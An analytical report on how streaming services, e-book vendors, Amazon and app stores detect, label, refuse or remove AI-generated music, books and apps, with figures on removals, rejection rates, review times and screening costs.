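The new figure in the October statement is the 50 million "slop and spam" tracks that Spotify has removed from its recommendations. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, and Holt (2026), in *Spotify Is Dancing Around Its AI 'Slop And Spam' Problem*, both note that the company has not deleted all of them. People can therefore still play many of them, and Spotify still pays for genuine plays. Spotify describes its catalogue as "over 100 million tracks". If both figures cover the same catalogue, the company has stopped recommending possibly close to half of it.

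Spotify does not sort tracks by whether AI made them. In its statement, it says it combines listeners' behaviour and feedback, upload patterns, song data and several outside AI detectors, and it concedes that AI detection "has limitations". Its total of 50 million tracks can therefore include a duplicate recording uploaded by a human spammer and may leave out a popular AI-made song. Deezer counted its 42 million tracks by origin, while Spotify's total is closer to a judgement of quality and conduct, so the two totals cannot show which company has more AI music or polices it more strictly.

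Judging conduct suits the problem of fraud better, since spam dilutes the royalty pool whether a person or an AI made it. But it gives outsiders less to check. A researcher could in principle run a second detector on tracks that Deezer has labelled, whereas a track that Spotify has stopped recommending may carry no public mark. Even its maker may be unable to tell whether Spotify demoted it or listeners weren't interested. Spotify wrote in 2025 that it would introduce its spam filter slowly to avoid penalizing the wrong uploaders, but musicians have to trust that it succeeded.

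### Spotify's badges and AI credits

One of Spotify's two kinds of public AI label is the "AI Persona" badge, which it began putting on artist profiles in September 2026 and had put on thousands by October. The badge concerns only whether the artist is a real person. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) recounts the dispute behind it, which concerned the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that gained a following in 2025 while its makers circulated AI-generated photographs of the members.

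Spotify says its reviewers check the name and pictures on a profile for a "photorealistic" identity that seems to be AI-generated. A real person who uploads entirely AI-made songs under their own name and photograph does not fit this description. On a strict reading, neither does an invented singer with a cartoon portrait. The reviewers started with artists above a certain audience size, to cover most of the profiles that people visit.

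Spotify normally stops recommending an artist who has a badge, except to listeners who have chosen to follow such artists. This gives the makers of AI personas a strong reason not to declare themselves, and the makers of small ones have a fair chance of escaping notice. Spotify tells listeners whether the artist declared the persona or the company imposed the badge, so declaring it brings some credit but does not restore the recommendations.

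AI credits, the other label, have no such penalty. Spotify launched them in April 2026, starting with DistroKid's customers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. Artists declare AI use through a distributor and can do so for specific roles, such as the vocals but not the lyrics. Spotify shows the credits only in its mobile app. It tells distributors that disclosure is optional for now and that they need not update older songs.

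Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day through its voluntary scheme, but one song can have several credits, so this figure can't be used to count the songs that have them. A service could check how honest its uploaders are by comparing the credits with a detector's results for the same songs, as SubmitHub did. Spotify already buys in several detectors, so it could publish this comparison.

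### Required tags, withheld royalties and a ban

Apple Music introduced Transparency Tags in March 2026 and intends to require record companies and distributors to use them on new deliveries. The tags cover AI use in a material part of a recording or its lyrics, among other things, so they apply to more uses of AI than Deezer's label does. Like Spotify's credits, however, they rely on suppliers to disclose AI use accurately.

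Tidal, a smaller streaming service, uses detection software and pays nothing for wholly AI-generated tracks, even when the plays are genuine. This makes fraud with AI tracks unprofitable when the software detects them. But if the software is wrong, a musician with real fans loses income, whereas a false flag at Deezer removes her tracks from recommendations but she is still paid for the plays she gets.

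By July 2026 Bandcamp had gone furthest, banning AI-generated tracks altogether, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* and The Next Web. Bandcamp is mainly a shop where fans buy songs and albums from the musicians who made them. Each sale pays that musician, so there is no shared pool for bots to drain, and Deezer's reasoning about royalties does not apply. The ban more likely protects the shop's reputation with customers who go there to support musicians.

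Bandcamp's AI ban is harder to run than Deezer's AI label. Bandcamp has to decide how much AI a song may contain, which Deezer largely avoids by flagging only songs made entirely with AI. A musician flagged by mistake would also lose the ability to sell on Bandcamp, so Bandcamp would need a lower false positive rate than a service that only demotes flagged songs. Bandcamp can expect little help from uploaders, because anyone who admits to using too much AI loses the right to sell there.

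## Records and investigations of book catalogues

Streaming services can count AI-made songs because every song passes through their software. Library e-books go through more intermediaries, and sometimes a reader is the first person to open the book. Vice reported that publishers sell e-book lending rights only through vendors such as OverDrive and Hoopla, so libraries can't buy them directly. These two vendors leave libraries with very different amounts of work.

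### Who does the checking

Libraries choose their own titles on OverDrive but take Hoopla's whole catalogue, so if Hoopla misses a bad book, patrons can borrow it without a librarian having selected it. Michael Blackwell, who directs a county library in Maryland, told 404 Media that he would vet every medical cookbook if he were choosing them himself. His library, like most, doesn't have the resources to comb through Hoopla's catalogue every week.

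Choosing books title by title takes time. A librarian who spoke anonymously to 404 Media said that looking into doubtful authors, their covers and their social media accounts took a great deal of time, and she wondered whether customers cared. Libraries also duplicate each other's work. If 1,000 libraries each spend ten minutes checking the same doubtful book, they spend about 167 hours in total on a check the vendor could have done once in ten minutes.

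The vendor can check items more cheaply, but it earns money from some of the mistakes. Luca Bartlomiejczyk, a librarian in Connecticut, described a patron who wants Kristin Hannah's novel *The Women* but borrows a summary of it because the word "summary" is in tiny print. The library pays for that loan, and pays again if the patron then borrows the real novel on Hoopla. Hoopla can therefore gain from a bad item on a single loan, which makes its loss (*h* in the filtering condition) negative. The loss becomes positive only if libraries get annoyed enough to leave, but Sarah Lamdan, a law professor, told Vice that many choose such bundles because they are cheaper.

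### What 404 Media found on Hoopla

On February 4, 2025, 404 Media reported that its reporter easily found books that seemed to be AI-generated on Hoopla under most of the search terms he or she tried. One was a cookbook for people with fatty liver disease by "Magda Tangy", whose only trace online was an author photograph with one slightly deformed earring. Another, about making money on YouTube, misspelled "monetization" on its cover. "Bill Tarino" had written about 40 books in a year, on subjects from Taylor Swift to home security. A publisher called IRB Media had hundreds of summaries of other people's books.

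Most of this evidence is circumstantial. A deepfake-detection company rated Tangy's photograph 85 percent likely to be AI-generated, but that score does not cover the recipes. The strongest case was a mystery novel, *The Unknown Guest*, whose US Copyright Office entry lists AI-generated text. 404 Media did not try to estimate what share of the catalogue AI had written.

Librarians had complained for years before this, including in the 2022 letter about Holocaust denial. *Library Future's Take on Hoopla's Content Problem* (2024) relays a critique by Laura Crossett and Jennie Rose Halperin, who found irrelevant, apparently AI-generated and pirated books at the top of Hoopla's search results. ReadersFirst, a library group that works on e-book lending, wrote in its comment *404 Media on Hoopla's AI Generated Content* that many librarians had also raised the matter with Hoopla's parent company.

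Hoopla emailed its customers six days after the article appeared, promising a plan, and again on February 14, describing measures it had already taken. 404 Media obtained both emails. Hoopla removed most summaries and some publishers, and was revising its policy on what to carry. It made exceptions for some suppliers of summaries, such as the publisher of the CliffsNotes study guides. The liver cookbook disappeared, but IRB Media still offered about a dozen summaries, and a Tarino book about Elon Musk remained in the catalogue, although nobody could borrow it.

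Hoopla said it had used "industry metadata standards" to find the AI-generated books. That method catches only publishers who admit to using AI, so it is poorly suited to finding books whose authors don't seem to exist. Halperin, who runs the advocacy group Library Futures, called the statement light on details. The episode shows that publicity can raise *h* quickly. Hoopla did more in the ten days after one article than it had done after the previous summer's complaints.

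### How Hoopla screens books now

Much of what Hoopla carries comes from companies that collect self-published books and distribute them in bulk. Hoopla reviews everything from these suppliers before adding it to the catalogue. It does not refuse the books outright, citing an estimate that independent authors accounted for nearly half of all e-books sold in 2024, compared with 20 percent for the five biggest publishers.

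The software that flags doubtful titles for Hoopla's analysts also checks for unusual sentences and mismatched cover art. When Hoopla rejects a book, it tells the supplier why, which helps honest suppliers send better books but also shows dishonest ones which signs to remove. Deezer tries to avoid this risk by labelling whole albums. Hoopla tries to limit it by tracking repeat offenders and examining unverified publishers more closely.

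Hoopla gives libraries a Collection Management Tool, where staff can list AI-generated books, AI-narrated audiobooks and summaries, and remove the ones they don't want. According to Hoopla, the tool uses both publishers' declarations and Hoopla's own flags. A library that relies only on the opt-out for publisher-tagged books may therefore keep books that Hoopla itself has flagged.

Hoopla counted nearly 20,000 titles declined and more than 75,000 accepted in January 2026, a refusal rate of 21 percent if the counts don't overlap. In June it reported receiving more than 3,400 books a day and blocking about 300, or 9 percent. Arrivals were only slightly lower in January, at about 3,100 a day, but refusals were more than twice as high, at about 645 a day.

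The drop in refusals from January to June does not establish that fewer unreliable books were arriving or that Hoopla had become less strict. January's refusals may include a backlog, because Hoopla holds suspect titles for review and some of them probably arrived earlier. Once Hoopla cuts off a supplier, it also has no more titles from that supplier to refuse. The categories differ too, since January's count covers titles that were "AI-generated or low-quality", while June's covers books blocked over "quality concerns", and it is unclear whether this includes everything the analysts later reject.

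By June, Hoopla had removed more than 220,000 titles that it had already admitted to its catalogue. At 300 a day, blocking that many before admission would take about two years. The total presumably includes the summaries removed in 2025, but Hoopla gives no starting date for the count.

Rakuten Kobo rejected 45 percent of the titles submitted to its self-publishing service, Kobo Writing Life, in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, attributed more than 80 percent of those rejections to books that were plainly AI-generated and very poor. That is more than 36 percent of all submissions. The headline of *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content*, a news summary from ALLi, an association of independent authors, instead attributes all the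 rejections to suspected AI content.

| Distributor | Period | Titles refused | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoopla | January 2026 | Nearly 20,000 | 21% (27% if the 75,000 include the refused titles) |
| Hoopla | June 2026 | About 300 a day | 9% |
| Kobo Writing Life | 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | 45% |

Kobo's higher rate doesn't prove it is stricter. Authors upload straight to Kobo Writing Life, whereas Hoopla gets some of its books from established publishers and suppliers, which may have already done some filtering. Neither company reports how many good books it refused by mistake. If Hoopla added 200 self-published novels from before 2020 to its review queue without telling its analysts, the share they declined would give a rough false positive rate for AI, and reading the declined books would show whether the refusals were justified.

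In *Why was my Book Rejected or Blocked*, Kobo Writing Life promises to give authors the reason for a rejection by email and on their account page. Hoopla instead gives its reasons to the supplier, which may not pass them on to the author.

### Vendors that rely on what publishers tell them

OverDrive, which owns the lending app Libby, doesn't refuse books for being AI-made. Its *Harnessing AI Responsibly* states that it asks publishers to identify such books and leaves the choice to librarians. *Libby Clarifies AI Policy, Faces Backlash For Including AI-Created Titles* (Somers, 2026) reported that readers objected when the company repeated this on social media in January 2026.

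By the middle of the year, OverDrive was preparing a setting that would let Libby's users choose whether to see AI-generated books, including those with AI narration, machine translation or AI art. Its new chief executive, Marc DeBevoise, described the plan to Roettgers in *How digital library app Libby prepares for the AI onslaught*. He also pointed out that most of Libby's more than 6 million books came out before modern chatbots and so cannot be AI-written. Publication date is a better test of origin than any detector and is free to check, but it doesn't help with recent books.

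Libby's AI filter will depend on publishers' labels for newer books because OverDrive doesn't plan to run its own detector, according to AInauten News' *Libby will filter out AI content, kind of* (2026). The filter will give publishers another reason not to declare AI use.

Suppliers of printed books know no more. In January 2026, three librarians from Salt Lake County, Utah, gave an online seminar on their new policy for AI-made books, and WebJunction (2026), a training service for library staff, published the audience's discussion. Someone who orders through Brodart, a library supplier, asked how to tell whether AI had made a book. Katie Wegner, one of the speakers, answered that Brodart relies on publishers to disclose this, so the catalogue entry may include a note if the publisher supplied one. Nobody knew of an AI filter at Ingram, a large book wholesaler. One participant had asked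 Ingram for a way to exclude self-published and print-on-demand books and learned that there was none.

Several people in the discussion said they had accidentally bought AI-made books, as had the Salt Lake County team. One participant had noticed that when a subject had few books, poor AI-made ones could suddenly appear. His library was fooled by one on "barndominiums", which are barns converted into or built as homes. Another participant usually learned from reviewers on Instagram and YouTube, not from the vendor, that a vendor was carrying AI-made books.

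Kara Huggard, another of the speakers, advised librarians to investigate only the books they suspected, since those from well-known publishers or authors don't need it. This keeps the work manageable and is probably right in most cases. But *Unexpected AI in the Collections* describes a new type of e-book from a global academic publisher, made of AI-written summaries repackaged by people. It appeared in the University of California's library catalogue without library staff having chosen it or known about it.

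### Amazon's declaration and daily cap

Independent authors mostly publish through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, the closest thing in book publishing to open upload. In September 2023, after months of talks with the Authors Guild, Amazon began requiring them to declare AI-generated text, images and translations whenever they publish a book or republish an edited one. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* treat a passage as AI-generated if a tool wrote it, even if a person then edited it substantially. Authors need not declare that they used a tool to correct or improve their own writing, which Amazon calls "AI-assisted", or that they used a chatbot to think up a plot.

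Organizations treat AI narration differently. *AI in Library Collections*, guidance from the Wisconsin library system IFLS, classifies an audiobook written by a person and narrated by AI as AI-assisted, while Libby's planned setting would let users hide it. Amazon's rule for books doesn't mention narration. A publisher could answer all three truthfully and give three different impressions of the same title.

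Amazon does not publish these declarations, though in 2023 a source told Publishers Weekly that this could change. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI-written text. In 20 percent of the books, the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI.

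Those 20 percent, about 2,900 books, may not all be violations. The sample includes books published before the rule took effect, and a detector may flag a human draft that a chatbot has polished, which Amazon exempts. Amazon could settle the matter by comparing the declarations it keeps private with a detector's results, and it could easily afford this. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count of 3.5 million self-published titles registered in the United States in 2025. Checking a thousand-word sample of each at 50 cents would cost $1.75 million.

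Amazon's other measure is a cap of three new titles a day, which it announced later the same month and confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023). The company said it had not seen a spike in publishing, expected the limit to affect very few people and would consider exceptions. The cap stops somebody from uploading thousands of files in an afternoon, but it still allows 1,095 books a year, which is far too many to slow a determined individual. An author known as Coral Hart, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, less than a fifth of the allowance. According to The Week's *When bots write books*, the journalist Kashmir Hill found an error-filled, AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon whose supposed author had published nine other books in the same week, when the cap would have allowed 21 in total.

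A much lower cap, say one book a week, would inconvenience few people who write their own books. But people could easily evade it with extra accounts unless Amazon tied each account to a verified person.

Amazon says it enforces its rules with software and human reviewers, may ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and lets authors appeal removals. It also forbids books that are "typically disappointing to customers", which lets it remove a bad book without proving who wrote it. Its ban on unauthorized summaries and study guides applies only outside the United States, so Amazon may still sell Americans a summary that Hoopla now refuses.

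People wronged by a book do some of the policing. The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, by a historian whose own work was targeted, reports that Amazon may take down AI-written books that exploit scholars' research once the scholars complain, but faces no penalty for having sold them. Complaints depend on someone noticing the book and having a personal reason to act. Hill could recognize a false biography of herself, but no one is in that position for a cookbook by an invented author.

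### Guides that could hurt somebody

Errors in cookbooks and field guides can cause physical harm that a refund can't undo, for example when a guide confuses a deadly mushroom with an edible one. American Libraries reported that the New York Mycological Society has told people to buy foraging guides only from known authors and foragers, because the choice "can literally mean life or death".

The liver cookbook is a milder example than it first appears, because 404 Media's reporter found no dangerous information in it. Blackwell was concerned that nobody had checked. He asked whether a dietitian had reviewed such books, and whether a cancer patient or someone recovering from stomach surgery might follow a recipe that their condition rules out. Neither publication reports that a reader fell ill, but this is weak reassurance, since someone with an upset stomach after dinner would have little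 reason to suspect the book and even less reason to tell the library.

The documented losses are smaller and mostly financial. For example, Sondra Eklund's library could not return the rabbit book. Librarians in Michigan told Bridge Michigan that AI-generated nonfiction often cites invented sources and makes false claims.

A vendor would struggle to pay for expert reading. Suppose a mycologist needs two hours, at $50 an hour, to check a foraging guide. If patrons borrow the guide 20 times at $2 a loan, it earns $40 before the publisher takes a share, which is less than half the $100 cost of the check. If 1 percent of the 3,400 books that Hoopla receives each day were about foraging or medicine, checking them all at that price would cost about $1.2 million a year.

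Checking the author is far cheaper, and the mycologists recommend it. An analyst paid $20 an hour could find out in ten minutes whether the writer of a mushroom guide has ever led a foraging walk or belonged to a society. Doing this for the same 34 books a day would cost about $41,000 a year. The check would have stopped Magda Tangy's cookbook. A text search might have stopped it too, because the book carried a disclaimer that its author and publisher "are not experts in the discussed topics". A vendor could reasonably hold any health book with a sentence like that until somebody has read it.

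### Quality control and censorship

Several of the librarians who spoke to 404 Media were nervous about complaining. Groups such as the conservative Moms for Liberty have been pressing American libraries to remove books about race and LGBTQ people, and the librarians did not want anyone to mistake their complaints about junk for the same thing. None of them wanted a book banned merely because AI wrote it. Halperin said the librarians were asking vendors that take public money to be accountable for what they sell and open about it.

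The vendors also cite censorship in their own defence. Hoopla writes that libraries must avoid censorship while protecting their collections, and OverDrive describes its role as "providing access, not restricting it". OverDrive's position saves it the cost of checking books. But a refusal by OverDrive would remove a book from tens of thousands of libraries at once, whereas one librarian's refusal affects one town.

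Librarians routinely refuse books for reasons unrelated to the author's opinions, and this is not usually called censorship. Chrissie Evaskis-Garrett, the interim director of the library in East Lansing, Michigan, said the AI books her staff had seen were so incoherent and inaccurate that they would have rejected them regardless of who wrote them. Judging books by their coherence and accuracy also seems the soundest rule for vendors, and it would allow them to sell a coherent AI-written thriller.

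Some seemingly neutral criteria also exclude human authors. Staff at Flat River, another Michigan library, won't buy a children's book without credible reviews. This keeps out most AI-made picture books, but also those by local authors who have no reviews yet.

Deciding what to remove is harder when a book's falsehoods are tied to its author's beliefs. After Hoopla removed the Holocaust-denial titles in 2022, the library groups that had complained said its response was insufficient. They pointed out that searches for "homosexuality" and "abortion" mostly returned self-published religious books that they considered designed to mislead and scare readers. Those writers would say that the groups objected to their religion. But much of the dispute was about which books appeared first in search results. Hoopla could have ranked reviewed and well-sourced books first and kept the religious ones lower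 down, which would have answered most of the complaint without removing anything.

Labels raise the same worry. When somebody at the Salt Lake County seminar proposed putting a sticker on AI-made books, Wegner replied that her library had decided against it. Another participant's library forbids unnecessary labels because a helpful sticker makes it easier to demand warnings on books that some people find inappropriate. A note in the catalogue is more discreet, but somebody else asked how many patrons read the catalogue record. After researching a title, IFLS adds such a note even when its staff only suspect AI. An author who wrote every word might reasonably want a way to challenge such a note.

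With Hoopla's tool, each library decides whether to block a publisher. This lets the vendor avoid the argument but does not settle it, because a library board could use the same option to block a publisher whose politics it dislikes.

Would-be censors also use chatbots. In *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, written for the American Library Association, Stroshane (2026) argues that a chatbot's answer depends on the request. People who want a book removed can phrase the question to suit their case. Stroshane did the reverse, asking ChatGPT to summarize the educational merits of *All Boys Aren't Blue*, George Johnson's memoir of growing up Black and queer. A vendor that uses a chatbot to judge quality would have the same problem. To test for it, the vendor could ask about each book twice, once for reasons to refuse it and once for reasons to carry it, and have a person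 review the book whenever the two answers lead to different decisions.

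## Submission counts and review times at app stores

Hoopla's analysts concentrate on the books that its software flags, while at Apple a person reviews every app and every update before release. App stores do more checking before release than the other three kinds of distributor, and more than the registries where programmers download packages of code. They are therefore a good test of whether a checkpoint can keep up once AI makes goods cheap to produce.

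### From enrolment to appeal

Apple checks the developer first, because nobody can submit an app without enrolling. In 2025 it refused more than 138,000 enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Refusing a developer saves Apple from reviewing everything that developer would have submitted.

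An enrolled developer uploads the app with a description, screenshots and privacy details, plus a working login if the app needs one. Software scans it for malware, and Apple also uses AI to compare it with existing apps and flag suspicious changes in updates. A human reviewer then examines the app. According to Apple's *App Review* page for developers, over 40 percent of unresolved issues come from incomplete apps, which crash, contain placeholder text or lack information the reviewer needs.

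When an app fails review, Apple tells the developer which guideline it broke. The developer can reply, fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal to the App Review Board. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 387,087 submissions that passed after an earlier rejection, so a rejection often amounts to a request for corrections.

Google Play relies more openly on software. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app, repeats checks after release, and uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Unlike Apple, it does not promise that a person looks at each app. It also moves some of the work to developers. Its tools warn them of common faults before they submit, and new personal accounts must test an app with 12 people for 14 days before releasing it, according to Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026). A fraudster could invent 12 testers,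 but the two-week wait still slows down anyone using throwaway accounts.

### Counting the new apps

Since 2025, many people have built apps by "vibe coding", or describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write the code. The research firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures estimate how many new apps appear in Apple's store.

| Period | Firm | New apps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Appfigures | 557,000 | Up 24% on 2024 |
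| 2025 | Sensor Tower | Nearly 600,000 | Up 30% on 2024 |
| January–March 2026 | Sensor Tower | 235,800 | Up 84% on the same months of 2025 |
| January–June 2026 | Sensor Tower | About 560,000 | Nearly the whole 2025 total |

The widely reported 84 percent rise in new apps compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, but many reports misread it as growth within one quarter. The figure comes from an article in The Information that makes the yearly comparison under a headline announcing an 84 percent jump "in Quarter". The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* (2026) and Small's *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* (2026) both describe it as growth in a single quarter. Sensor Tower's numbers rule that out. An 84 percent rise to 235,800 implies about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025, which leaves an average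 of about 157,000 for each of the other three quarters that year. The first quarter of 2026 was 50 percent above that average, and probably less than 50 percent above the final quarter of 2025, because the number was rising. Digital Today reports that Appfigures found a similar yearly rise of 80 percent for the same quarter.

The two totals for 2025 probably differ because the Appfigures count of 557,000 is incomplete. *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year in Nearly a Decade* (Ariel, 2025) gave that count on December 5. If the count stopped then, the remaining weeks would have added over 40,000 apps at the year's average pace, for a total of about 600,000, which matches Sensor Tower's. The Next Web, however, gives 557,000 as the full-year figure.

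About 324,000 of the apps in the half-year count appeared between April and June, over a third more than in the previous quarter. TechSpot (2026) expects the 2026 total to pass the record of 890,000 set in 2016. Appfigures puts the 2016 total at more than a million, but doubling the count for the first half of 2026 gives 1.12 million, which would exceed both figures.

Nobody has counted how many of these apps were written with help from AI. The Information infers that AI contributed to the rise because it followed the release of AI coding tools such as Claude Code. That is probably right, but Ariel also credits cheap publicity on TikTok and the spread of subscriptions, which would attract developers even without AI.

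News reports often call new apps "submissions", although most submissions are updates or second attempts. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 175,000 a week. In April 2026 it said it had been handling more than 200,000 a week. Weekly submissions had therefore risen by at least 14 percent, while the number of new apps had risen by 84 percent. A new app presumably takes longer to review than a bug fix, so the increase in reviewers' work presumably lies between those two figures.

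### Two days or several weeks

Apple denies that reviews are taking longer. It told The Information that it processes 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours and takes 1.5 days on average, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. Apple's developer page still lists 90 percent in under 24 hours, as the developer Tsai (2026) points out in *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing*.

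Tsai's page collects other developers' reports from March to October 2026. Several developers reported review times of around five days for Mac apps, with iPhone apps usually faster. In *App Store Connect*, a section of Apple's developer forum, the maker of a task manager reported that an update had waited more than three weeks. In October, small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that some approvals took several weeks and that they had seen no similar slowdown at Google (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026).

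Both sides can be right. If reviews average 1.5 days overall and the fastest 90 percent average one day, the slowest 10 percent average six days. At 200,000 submissions a week, that is 20,000 slow reviews, enough to produce many forum complaints.

Data from Runway, a company that sells release software to app teams, suggest shorter waits. Choicely reports that Runway's monthly average queue times ranged from 6 to 15 hours between February and September 2026. Runway's customers are mostly experienced teams, and its method trims extreme values, so an app that waited three weeks may not be counted. Forum posts are biased toward long waits, because few people write about an app that passed in two hours.

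More apps may not be the only cause of the delays. In August the developer Marco Arment wrote that waits of six days or more had begun suddenly about a month earlier, rather than growing gradually with AI coding. Runway's average did double between June and July, although it had been even higher in February. A sudden jump suggests a change in Apple's staffing or procedures as well as more submissions.

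App reviewers have long had little time per app. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month*, a developer's blog post, estimates from Apple's 2024 figures of fewer than 500 reviewers and over 130,000 submissions a week that reviewers have less than ten minutes per submission. At 200,000 submissions a week, the same staff would have six minutes for each. Fortune (2009) reported that Apple had 40 reviewers for 8,500 submissions a week and assigned at least two to each, which gave each reviewer less than six minutes per submission. Software now does more of the searching, so a reviewer can probably check more in six minutes than in 2009.

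At $30 an hour, six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $3, so reviewing 200,000 submissions a week costs about $31 million a year. Apple could easily afford to double that spending. It has little reason to hurry, because delays hurt the developer.

Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, expects Apple to start charging instead. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his prediction that a first submission will stay free but each app will get a limited number of free updates a year, probably four, after which its developer will have to pay. This would discourage people who flood the queue, but careful developers who fix bugs often would have to pay too.

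Friedman (2026) argues in *The App Store review process needs fixing* that reviewing bug fixes for old apps takes time away from catching scams, such as the fake LastPass password manager that got through. He suggests a programme for trusted developers. This would save time but make trusted accounts worth buying or stealing.

### Replit, Vibecode and Anything

Apple has also been in dispute with companies whose iPhone apps build other apps. Replit, Vibecode and Anything let users describe a program, have an AI model write it and try the result on the phone. Replit showed the generated program in a web page embedded in its own app, so users were running code that did not exist when Apple reviewed the app.

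Guideline 2.5.2 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbids apps from downloading or running code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". Without such a rule, review would offer little protection, because a fraudster could submit a harmless calculator, wait for approval and then have it download a fake banking page. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps because they had been changed after approval to commit financial fraud.

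The vibe coding app Anything came out in November 2025, and Apple blocked its updates from December. Its makers say they tried four technical fixes. One moved previews from the app to a web browser, but Apple rejected that update and removed the app on March 26, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Apple restored it on April 3 and soon removed it again. According to AIChief, the company says Apple had told it not to market itself as an "app maker".

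Replit's dispute ended differently. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie and said he would go to court (iClarified, *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'*, 2026). Two weeks later, on May 15, he announced that the companies had "worked things out", and Replit released its first update in four months. Neither company explained what had changed, according to AppleInsider (2026).

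Some of Apple's demands fit its security argument. It reportedly asked Replit to open previews in an outside browser, where the new code runs outside the reviewed app. Apple's rejection of a similar change from Anything is harder to explain. *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Vibecode could expect approval if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) notes that Vercel's similar product, v0, faced no such limit. Critics suspect a commercial motive because Apple has its own programming tool, Xcode, and takes a commission on sales through its store. The evidence doesn't settle this, since unreviewed code is a real risk and either security or commercial interests could explain the uneven enforcement.

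Guideline 2.5.2 protects Apple's review but does not set a standard of quality. The accurate recipe converter described earlier would break the rule if someone generated and ran it inside Replit, while a tip calculator that gets every sum wrong would comply if all its code was in the package Apple reviewed. The rule also does not depend on who wrote the code. AppleInsider points out that Apple's action does not affect apps that people vibe-code on a Mac and submit in the usual way.

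The protection is also incomplete because, as Friedman notes, many apps take their content and settings from servers the developer controls, so an app can behave differently the day after approval without downloading any new code.

### Rules on quality, and how often Apple uses them

Apple told The New York Times that it holds all apps to the same standards however developers built them, according to TweakTown's *Vibe coding is flooding the App Store with new apps* (2026). Some of those standards concern reliability: Apple rejects apps that crash or contain false information, and a drug dose calculator must come from a drug maker, hospital, university or similar body, or have a regulator's approval. Checking who made an app takes little effort, as it does for mushroom guides.

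In June 2026 Apple also tightened guideline 4.3(b), its rule on spam. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which Apple will refuse new flashlight, wallpaper, simple timer and fortune-telling apps unless they are meaningfully different or better. Apple may also remove existing ones that their makers do not improve or that "do not attract customers". The last condition resembles Deezer's deletion of AI tracks that nobody plays, and Apple could use it to remove a well-made app that has few users.

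| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.93 million (25%) | 2.09 million (23%) |
| Apple: apps removed after release | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Google Play: apps blocked before release | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Google Play: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Apple's overall rejection rate combines very different rates for new apps and updates. In 2025, Apple rejected over 1.2 million submissions of new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Nearly 600,000 new apps reached the store. If Apple approved no others, it rejected about two in three new submissions but only about one in nine updates. Developers often resubmit, so the share of new apps that were never approved was much lower than two in three.

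Apple made most of the rejections under its "Performance" rules, which cover whether an app works and matches its description. It cited these rules about 1.35 million times. It cited its "Design" rules, which cover copycats, spam and apps that do too little, about 416,000 times. A submission can count under more than one set of rules.

Apple rarely removes an app for poor quality once it is on sale. Removals doubled in 2025, but 90,608 were for fraud and 72,271 were part of a clean-up of outdated apps. Only 418 were for spam and 279 for copying. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423, or 1.6 percent. That percentage doesn't show how often Apple removes apps by mistake, because Apple judges the appeals itself and says that most of them concern fraud or illegal apps.

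Google's totals of blocked apps fell, and Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that the company attributes the drop to deterrence. Its testing and identity rules may have deterred people from submitting bad apps, but the totals would also fall if Google's checks had started to miss more of them. Only a search of the store for bad apps could distinguish the two explanations.

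### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude. Google Play explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people. The Tech Transparency Project, a research arm of the American nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, searched Google's and Apple's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". Its January 2026 report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could produce such pictures.

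Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI "nudify" apps* adds that 38 of them were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The headline of People of Color in Tech's *100-Plus "Nudify" Apps Found On Apple's App Store And Google Play* (2026) counts those 38 twice. That article also gives TTP's estimates of 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. TTP selected apps by what they could do, so the download figure overstates the abuse if some of the apps also have innocent uses. At the highest commission of 30 percent, the stores' share of the revenue would be about $35 million. In the filtering condition, the store's loss *h* from such an app is negative until somebody publicizes it.

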